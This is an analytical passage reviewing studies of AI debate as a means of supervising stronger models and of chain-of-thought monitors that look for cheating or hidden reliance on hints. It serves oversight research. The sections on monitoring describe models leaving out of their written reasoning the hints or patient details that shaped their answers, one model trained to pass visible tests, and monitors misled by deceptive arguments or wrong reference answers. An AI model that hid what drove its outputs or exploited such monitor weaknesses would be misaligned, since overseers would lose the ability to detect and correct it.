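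An extract may not be enough for the judge to identify the right answer. One of the questions asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the line in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The quotation is genuine, but the judge still has to decide whether to believe that interpretation.

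Both studies are good tests of whether arguments add anything to well-chosen extracts. They are weaker tests of debate as a way to supervise an expert, because every judge could also search the passage.

### Hiding the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software had verified. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates revealed less of the story than consultancies did (an average of 3.5%, compared with 5.8%), so the advantage of debate didn't come from showing the judge more of the text.

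No separate group judged the answers without a debate, but each judge gave a probability for each answer before the debate began. In 91% of debates, these probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so the judges began with almost no preference between the answers.

Judges also gave probabilities at the end, and their score depended on them:

Score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge asked for another round

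A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and then says 95% scores about −0.17 if right and −4.42 if wrong. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Consultancy judges would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping, even though they picked the right answer 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for extra rounds, which lowered scores by 0.15 to 0.2 points in a typical consultancy of four rounds.

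When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges got 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies right, not a significant difference. But GPT-4 supplied less than half as many quotations per round as people did. Judges did better when the GPT-4 consultant was defending the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was bad at deception, which helped judges recognize when it was defending the wrong answer.

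If so, the judges were using a shortcut, because someone who notices a clumsy lie can choose the other answer without learning anything about the story. The shortcut fails when the liar is skilled, and human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo for the debaters in three-round debates. They made the debaters more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and they told judges to trust only verified quotations.

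| What the judge received | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full story | 92.5% | Not tested |

Debate closed about 62% of the gap between a model judge with no help and one with the full story, while consultancy closed about 13%. For human judges, Khan and colleagues use the 89% from the original dataset as the minimum a judge with the story would score.

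The human score of 60% comes from 24 questions and the 88% from a different set of 47, because nobody could judge the same question twice. The 28-point difference is probably too large to come from the choice of questions alone, but using different sets makes its exact size uncertain.

The model judge's 48% suggests that it didn't recall the stories, which are in the public domain and probably in its training data. But the wrong options were tempting, so a few recalled answers could have made up for many bad guesses. A judge-alone baseline also can't rule out that a quoted line might help a model recall a story that it couldn't recall from the question alone.

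### Quotations or arguments?

Khan and colleagues also removed either the quotations or the arguments from the transcript to test which helped the judge. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, did worst with only arguments, better with both, and best with only quotations, in consultancy as well as debate. So when the judge already had quotations, adding arguments must have helped the wrong side more than the right one, which fits what Parrish and colleagues found with people. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% also said they relied mainly on quotations.

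This is fairly strong evidence that the judge's accuracy came mostly from the text of the story, but it doesn't show that the judge understood the text. If the debater with the right answer can usually find more lines to quote, a judge could do well by counting them, and the workers in the first study by Parrish and colleagues did favour answers with more extracts.

Judges became more accurate as debaters on both sides became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This counts against the idea that judges respond only to rhetoric. Persuasiveness is apparently more helpful to judges seeking the right answer when the speaker has an opponent, perhaps because the more persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations.

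The opponent's rebuttals may help the judge less than having both sides' arguments to compare. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to win debates about stories the judge could not see, which raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points. They also tried *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but the two consultants never see each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, which has only one consultant.

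In ordinary consultancy, judges agree too readily. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time. Since the consultant was right only half the time, at least 22% of the judge's verdicts must have been wrong. A judge that reads a case for both answers can't agree with everything it reads.

### When nothing is hidden

Hiding a story from the judge imitates an expert's extra knowledge, but real experts also reason better than the people who supervise them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports debates on nine tasks with 128 questions each. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article. In the other six, which included maths, logic and questions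 about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than alone. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro had no significant gain, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than when it answered alone. Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

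These results suggest that much of the benefit in the story experiments came from the debaters passing on text that the judge didn't have. Passing on text is a use of evidence, but it is closer to retrieval than to exposing a bad argument.

Kenton and colleagues also tested *open consultancy*, where the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. On the tasks with hidden articles, it chose the right answer 88% of the time, so a judge could score 88% by always agreeing. Judges scored higher on these tasks with an open consultant than in debates where one side chose its own answer. But their accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong, so they were mostly agreeing with it. They were much better at spotting a wrong choice in the debates. Because the consultant is usually right, the overall score barely reflects this weakness, just as a monitor that flags nothing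 has high accuracy when cheating is rare.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked when debate helps a judge that can already see everything. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of it acts as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. Neither has to argue for an answer it rates as wrong. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

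The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from debate. This score averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
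| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, but all the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often when given a critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims.

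They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings. In each pairing, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the results can't show whether both are necessary. A judge that checks everything may still gain nothing from a critic who knows no more than the judge does.

The judges may also have copied the critic's verdict instead of checking the critique. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, and a judge that simply copied would match it exactly. The high rates of checking count against pure copying, but they come from what the judges wrote, and a model can write out a derivation and still defer to the critic. Giving the judge some deliberately wrong critiques could help settle this, because only a judge that checks would reject many of them.

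Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. also found no gain from extra rounds of debate. The exception is the human debates run by Michael et al., where a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a false claim.

### Recording what the judge believed

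The judges of stories began with almost no opinion, but people who oversee real models often have one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before showing them a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair was about US policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it amounted to exploratory research. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never flew is likely to choose the false statement.

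Each judge chose a statement, said how confident they were, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers recruited roughly as many people with true general beliefs about the topics as with false ones. There was no source text, so the debaters argued from background knowledge and the judges had no verified quotations to rely on.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. The same people answered both times, so the gain can't come from one group knowing more than another, as it could if different people supplied the judge-alone baseline.

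The debate group's starting score was below the 50% that guessing would give. A debate that only made people doubt their beliefs and guess would have raised accuracy to about 50%, even if nobody had learned which statement was true. The consultancy group started at about 51%, so guessing could not have raised its score. The debate group went from 38 to 53 right answers from 92 people, and with so few people, the final 57.6% isn't clearly different from guessing.

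Another group read the same kind of debate, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before they discussed the debate. That rise is not significant after correction for multiple tests, but the two groups' pooled accuracy after the debate was 61.3%, which doubt alone would not explain. Debate probably helped these people find the truth, though by less than the 16-point rise suggests.

The effect on model judges depended on the model. When Carro and colleagues simply asked the models for their beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and three other commercial models changed little. These models all began at about 85% or higher, so they had far less room to improve than the human judges, who started out mostly wrong. The contrast in the paper's title partly reflects this difference in starting accuracy.

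To create models with false beliefs, the researchers also wrote a belief into the instructions. Debate then seemed to have no overall effect on the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, which went from 52.3% to 50.8%. The table separates the judges by the belief they received.

| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| True belief, debate | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| False belief, debate | 13.1% | 8.1% |
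| True belief, consultancy | 92% | 75% |
| False belief, consultancy | 11% | 21% |

Consultancy moved this judge more than debate did. The consultant argued for the truth half of the time, so the accuracy of a judge that tends to agree with it will drift towards 50% from above or below. The consultancy transcript clearly influenced the verdicts without making them more accurate overall. Debate instead slightly strengthened whatever belief the judge already had.

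Gemini 2.5 Pro responded better. When it was assigned a false belief, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, and its overall accuracy rose by about 10 points. It still kept the false belief in most cases. This isn't clearly a failure to use evidence, because the instructions told the model what to believe and it may just have been following them. A better test of how a model weighs arguments against its own convictions would use claims that it gets wrong without any instructions, as Sun and colleagues did for fact-checking.

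### Changing the story

None of these studies changed the story so that the other answer became correct, which would separate the effect of the judge's prior from the effect of the transcript. In one debate published by Arnesen and colleagues, the question is why a family is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a passage from the story in which a relative looks forward to building up a community. The other says they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather's boast that he has made a hundred million dollars.

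A tester could write two versions of this story, one in which the family clearly intends to found a colony and one in which it is clearly travelling for profit, and run a new debate about each with the same question and options. A judge who always finds missionaries more plausible would get exactly one of the two right, so pair accuracy would reveal the bias.

Even when the story is changed, a judge can get both versions right from rhetoric alone, without using the quotations. The debater with the right answer often argues better, and models tend to argue weakly for answers they can identify as false. If the profit motive became true, the debater defending it would probably sound more convincing, and a judge that relied only on confidence would change its verdict along with the story.

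The tester would therefore have to mix the two debates, taking the arguments from one and the quotations from the other. With the prose and the quotations varied separately, there are four transcripts:

| | Quotations from the colony version | Quotations from the profit version |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments from the colony debate | Colony | Profit |
| Arguments from the profit debate | Colony | Profit |

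Each cell shows the verdict that the quotations support. A judge who reads the quotations gets all four right. A judge who follows the more convincing prose gets two right, and so does one who always picks the same answer. Each of these two gets a different pair of cells wrong, because the judge who follows the prose changes its verdict between the rows.

Khan and colleagues' experiment, which removes quotations, is easier to run, but it can't show whether a judge reads the quotations or only counts them, because accuracy could fall in either case. If each side has the same number of quotations in all four transcripts, the judge can't gain accuracy by counting them.

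In some of the mixed transcripts, a debater would seem to quote lines that undermine its own case, and a judge might reasonably suspect a mistake, as with swapped reference answers. Telling judges to trust verified quotations over the debaters' claims would at least make clear which verdict is right. The tester should also use newly written stories, since a model judge that remembers a published story could resist the altered version for reasons unrelated to the debate.

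## Monitoring: what a monitor learns from a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*. They write it mainly to work out an answer, unlike debaters, who write to persuade a judge. AI companies already use monitors to read this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a coding task.

Researchers often test monitors by adding a hint to a maths problem, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The monitor must then decide whether the model relied on the hint. Its evidence is the model's reasoning, but it can also form a prior from the problem, the hint or the model's final answer.

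### What a monitor scores without the reasoning

Suppose a monitor has to predict whether a model cheated on coding tasks. Half of the tasks come from a family on which the model cheats 80% of the time, and half from a family on which it cheats 20%. A monitor that sees only the task can be right 80% of the time by predicting cheating on every task in the first family and none in the second. If a monitor that also reads the reasoning is right 85% of the time, reading the reasoning has added 5 points. The gain would look like 35 points if the baseline were a monitor that flags nothing, which is right 50% of the time.

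The prompt-only score is a partial-input baseline, like a debate judge's score without the debate. It matters most when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that a monitor can predict which answers are wrong by recognising difficult questions.

A monitor may also be able to solve the task itself. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a monitor read part of a model's reasoning on a multiple-choice question and predicted its answer. The researchers let the monitor reply "N/A" to make it less likely to work out the answer from its own knowledge. That probably helps, but only testing the monitor without the reasoning would show how often it could have predicted the answer anyway.

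A tester can remove much of a monitor's prior about cheating by running each task many times and keeping equal numbers of runs with and without cheating. Knowing the task then doesn't help the monitor guess whether a particular run involved cheating.

### The best possible monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, define three kinds of monitor by what they read. A *prompt-only monitor* reads the prompt, an *output monitor* reads the prompt and the model's final output, and a *reasoning monitor* reads the prompt and the chain of thought. They define *uplift* as

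Uplift = best achievable accuracy with prompt and reasoning − best achievable accuracy with prompt alone

"Best achievable" means the accuracy of an ideal monitor that has complete information about the model's behavior. Uplift can't be negative, because an ideal monitor can ignore reasoning that doesn't help. But confusing reasoning can make a real monitor less accurate.

Anwar and colleagues prove that uplift is at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the mutual information between the reasoning and the monitored property once the prompt is known. If the reasoning adds no information about the property, there can be no uplift. Otherwise the limit is loose. In the coding example, the prompt leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the model cheated, but the formula would allow a 5-point uplift even if the reasoning supplied less than 0.002 bits.

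Reasoning can also be informative without producing any uplift. In the family with 80% cheating, suppose an ideal monitor that reads the reasoning assigns a 95% probability of cheating to half of the runs and 65% to the other half. "Cheated" is still the best guess for every run, so accuracy stays at 80%, but the reasoning would help someone choose which runs to inspect by hand. It therefore helps to measure both how often a monitor's verdicts are right and how well it ranks runs by their likelihood of cheating.

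A model's reasoning can reveal a lot about its output without revealing anything about the monitored property. For example, a chain of thought might show which sorting method a program will use but not whether the program cheats on its tests. Anwar and colleagues therefore conclude that a link between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for uplift.

Their definitions assume the property depends only on the prompt and the output. That works for cheating in code, which an expert could in principle find by reading the program. It doesn't work well for reliance on a hint, because the output is 1020 whether the model copied the hint or solved the problem.

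### Missing information and failed extraction

A monitor can fail because the model's reasoning lacks the necessary information or because the monitor doesn't extract information that is there. A better monitor can fix only the second problem.

Anwar and colleagues divide failed extraction into two errors. In the first, the *information gap*, the monitor misunderstands what the model is going to do. In the second, *elicitation error*, the monitor understands this but misjudges whether it counts as the property being monitored. For example, if a model writes that it will return the expected values for the listed tests, one monitor might not realise that the program will fail on other inputs, while another might realise this but not regard it as cheating. The name "information gap" is unfortunate because it suggests that the reasoning lacks information, when in fact the monitor has misread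 it.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade reasoning on two scales from 0 to 4. *Legibility* measures whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage* measures whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. When they deleted steps from good reasoning to check the grader, coverage scores fell but legibility scores often stayed high. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged at least 95% of the maximum on both scales when they solved difficult problems.

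The two scores can differ widely. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on programming tasks, rewarding it only for passing the visible tests. After training, its reasoning scored a perfect 4.0 for legibility but 0.8 for coverage. A monitor could easily read the reasoning, but much of the information it needed was missing.

High coverage doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains what a monitor is looking for. A model could take an answer from a hint, then write a complete, correct derivation that deserves full marks for coverage but never mentions the hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 11.8% of the responses influenced by a misleading hint acknowledged it in neither the reasoning nor the answer. When the reasoning did acknowledge the hint, the final answer left it out 55.4% of the time, so a monitor that read only answers would have missed those cases.

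*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Missing information may therefore become a bigger problem.

Monitors can also find problems that aren't there. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that monitors based on language models often flagged harmless reasoning. A test that counts only the cases a monitor catches would reward flagging too much.

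### Crediting the monitor only for what the hint changed

To find out how often a model relied on a hint, testers run the same question many times with the hint and many times without it. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, used the right answer as the hint and presented it as the user's guess. They then calculated, for each question:

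Share due to the hint = (accuracy with hint − accuracy without hint) / accuracy with hint

Monitorability score = flag rate / share due to the hint, up to a maximum of 100%

The flag rate is the share of right answers given with the hint for which the monitor says that the model used it.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. The hint raises accuracy by 60 points, so at least 60/80, or 75%, of the right answers given with the hint are due to it. If the monitor flags 45% of those right answers, its score is 45/75, or 60%. It would score 100% if it flagged 75% or more, since the model could have reached the other right answers without the hint.

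A *looped* model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces each word, so it can do more computation without writing more. Wang and colleagues increased the loops from four to eight in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. When the prompt told the model not to mention the hint, its score on logic questions fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores on several other kinds of question hardly changed, and looped models in general were no harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

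They ran each question only four times in each condition and kept questions where the hint seemed to help, so some of the apparent effects could be luck. A model that is right half the time with or without a hint will still do better with the hint in 36% of comparisons. A monitor would lose points for correctly seeing no influence on those questions. When comparing numbers of loops, Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only questions where the hint seemed to help at all three settings they tried, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time.

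### What the score leaves uncertain

The score assumes that the monitor's flags fell on the right cases as far as possible. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that it is an upper limit on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor caught, and derive a lower limit:

Lower limit = (flag rate + share due to the hint − 100%) / share due to the hint, or zero if this is negative

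In the example, 75 of every 100 right answers are due to the hint. If the monitor flags 45 of the 100, it could have caught anywhere from 27% to 60% of the hint-caused answers. The figure is 60% if all 45 flags are on those 75 answers. It is 27% if 25 of the flags are on the 25 answers the model would have given anyway, which leaves only 20 flags for the 75.

The choice of limit can change a conclusion. After Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to describe how it used hints, its result on logic questions rose by 12 points with the upper limit and fell by 6 with the lower one.

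The two limits meet if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. Hinting at wrong answers that the model is unlikely to choose by itself should help meet this condition. However, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) points out that reliance on such a hint is obvious from the answer. The monitor could then do well without reading the reasoning.

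False alarms are harder to measure. A monitor that flags everything gets the maximum score, so Fu and colleagues multiply the score by the share of unflagged runs among those that don't end in the hinted answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use such a correction, because a hint can influence a run that ends in a different answer. The correction would count a correct flag on that run as a false alarm.

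A monitor can get a perfect score, even after the correction, without using the model's reasoning. It only has to flag every run in which the model gives the hinted answer. This rule catches all the runs it should and flags none of those with other answers. It also wrongly flags runs in which the model would have given the hinted answer anyway, but the test can't identify those runs.

Researchers therefore need other evidence that the monitor is reading the model's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), the monitor knew which influence to look for but not whether the model's output had changed. Its verdicts matched human verdicts in 88% of 120 cases, which suggests that it mostly judged the text as a person would.

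Bürger and colleagues applied the same logic to influences that nobody had planted as hints. They gave models difficult medical cases with and without particular patient details. To ensure that the written reasoning mattered, they looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right diagnoses and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned this influence.

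This looks like missing information, and it shows that a model can need its reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out something that affected the answer. But Bürger and colleagues set a demanding standard, because they assume that any detail with a sizeable effect is a key factor that the reasoning should mention. If a patient's sex slightly shifts the model's judgement at many steps, there may be no single step where the model would naturally mention it.

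### Reading the text or probing the model

Ferreira and colleagues compared monitors that read text with *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They used versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and gave them hints that pointed to the right answer. To label each case, they ran the model once with the hint and once without it, always taking the most probable next word. They counted the model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to the hinted one when the hint was added.

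These labels close the loophole because a monitor now loses credit for flagging an answer the model also gave without the hint. They aren't perfect, since any added sentence might switch a model from a wrong answer to a right one when it is nearly undecided between the two.

The ordinary model relied on hints too little for some of the comparisons, so the researchers trained it to rely on them more. They measured monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random case of reliance higher than a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table covers the version that writes out its reasoning. The first two columns are calculated from the published scores on new datasets and the published changes.

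| Monitor | Maths | Commonsense questions | New maths dataset | New commonsense dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags any answer that matches the hint | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Language model with instructions | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Language model trained as a monitor | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

On maths, reading the text worked about as well as probing. When the model relied on a hint, its answer contradicted the last step of its calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. A monitor could therefore do well by checking whether the answer matched that last step.

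Commonsense questions leave more room for a plausible argument for the hinted answer. On these questions, the answer was missing from the reasoning in only 26% of the cases where the model relied on the hint, and the probe did much better than the text monitors. Training a monitor for the task raised its score by only about a point compared with giving it instructions. This suggests that the text lacked the information, though a stronger monitor might have found more in it.

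The researchers also trained a text monitor on a version of the model that answered without writing out its reasoning. This monitor scored 0.87 on maths and 0.71 on commonsense questions, so the written reasoning seems to have added about 5 points to the monitor's score on maths and nothing on commonsense questions. This is only a rough estimate, because the two versions were different models. Without hints, the version that wrote no reasoning solved 25% of the maths problems, while the other solved about 60%.

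Two further versions reasoned in internal numerical states instead of words. Probes scored about 0.90 on maths for both, so reliance on hints was still detectable without readable text. But on the new commonsense dataset, the probes' scores fell to 0.74 for one version and 0.53, close to guessing, for the other. All these models are tiny by current standards and learned to rely on hints through special training, so the results are only weak evidence of how well probes would work on a frontier model.

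### Exchanging reasoning between runs

None of these scores directly shows whether a particular monitor's verdict depends on the reasoning. A tester could check this by swapping the reasoning between runs of the same task.

Suppose a model cheated in one run of a coding task and not in another. The tester shows the monitor the same task twice, first with the reasoning from one run and then with the reasoning from the other. As with other minimal pairs, a monitor that ignores the reasoning gives the same answer both times and gets one wrong. If the monitor normally sees the finished program too, the tester shows the same program both times, changes only the reasoning, and tells the monitor to judge from the reasoning alone.

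Swapping reasoning between runs can reveal much more than comparing accuracies. In the earlier example, the monitor that saw only the task scored 80% and the one that read the reasoning scored 85%. Suppose the second monitor relies entirely on the reasoning and is equally good at recognising cheating and honest runs. The test then pairs each run with the reasoning from another randomly chosen run of the same task, and scores the monitor's verdicts against what happened in the original run.

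In the family with 80% cheating, the second monitor flags

(0.8 × 0.85) + (0.2 × 0.15) = 71%

of the runs. Since the new reasoning has no connection to the original run, the monitor's verdict is right with probability

(0.71 × 0.8) + (0.29 × 0.2) = 63%.

The other family gives the same result. After the exchange, accuracy therefore falls from 85% to 63% for the monitor that reads the reasoning and stays at 80% for the one that ignores it. The two differed by only 5 points before the exchange because the task and the reasoning usually supported the same verdict.

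Nobody appears to have published this test of a monitor, though some studies have used parts of it. To reward informative reasoning in training, Anwar and colleagues measured the probability of each output after its own reasoning. They compared this with the output's average probability after the reasoning from 16 runs of the same prompt. If the two probabilities are 80% and 20%, the output is four times as likely after its own reasoning as it is on average. This comparison tests whether the model's output depends on its reasoning, but it doesn't involve a monitor.

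In the commonsense cases where the model had relied on a hint, Ferreira and colleagues replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a randomly chosen different question, then showed the result to a monitor. The monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82, which shows that it could use a mismatch between reasoning and answer. This doesn't show that it could distinguish between two plausible arguments about the same question. Only the hint-reliant cases had their reasoning replaced, so the monitor could identify them just by detecting the replacement.

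Yeadon and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the reasoning and changing the answer that the monitor used to check it. They collected 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions and had eight monitors look for errors in the reasoning. Some monitors' prompts included the correct answer and a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. With the answer, the monitors' average accuracy rose from 64% to 80%, counting flawed and sound solutions equally. But they improved only at finding errors in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

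The researchers then took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that those answers were correct. The monitors flagged the same reasoning 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. When the researchers took 50 sound solutions and supplied a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, the flagging rate rose by 58 points.

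Some of this is sensible. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 130 had no errors, so a monitor has good reason to consider an error less likely when it is told that the answer is right. If the solution contradicts the supposedly correct answer, there should be an error somewhere. But in 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors inferred from the answer that a sound solution must contain an error, then marked a specific step in the middle of it as wrong.
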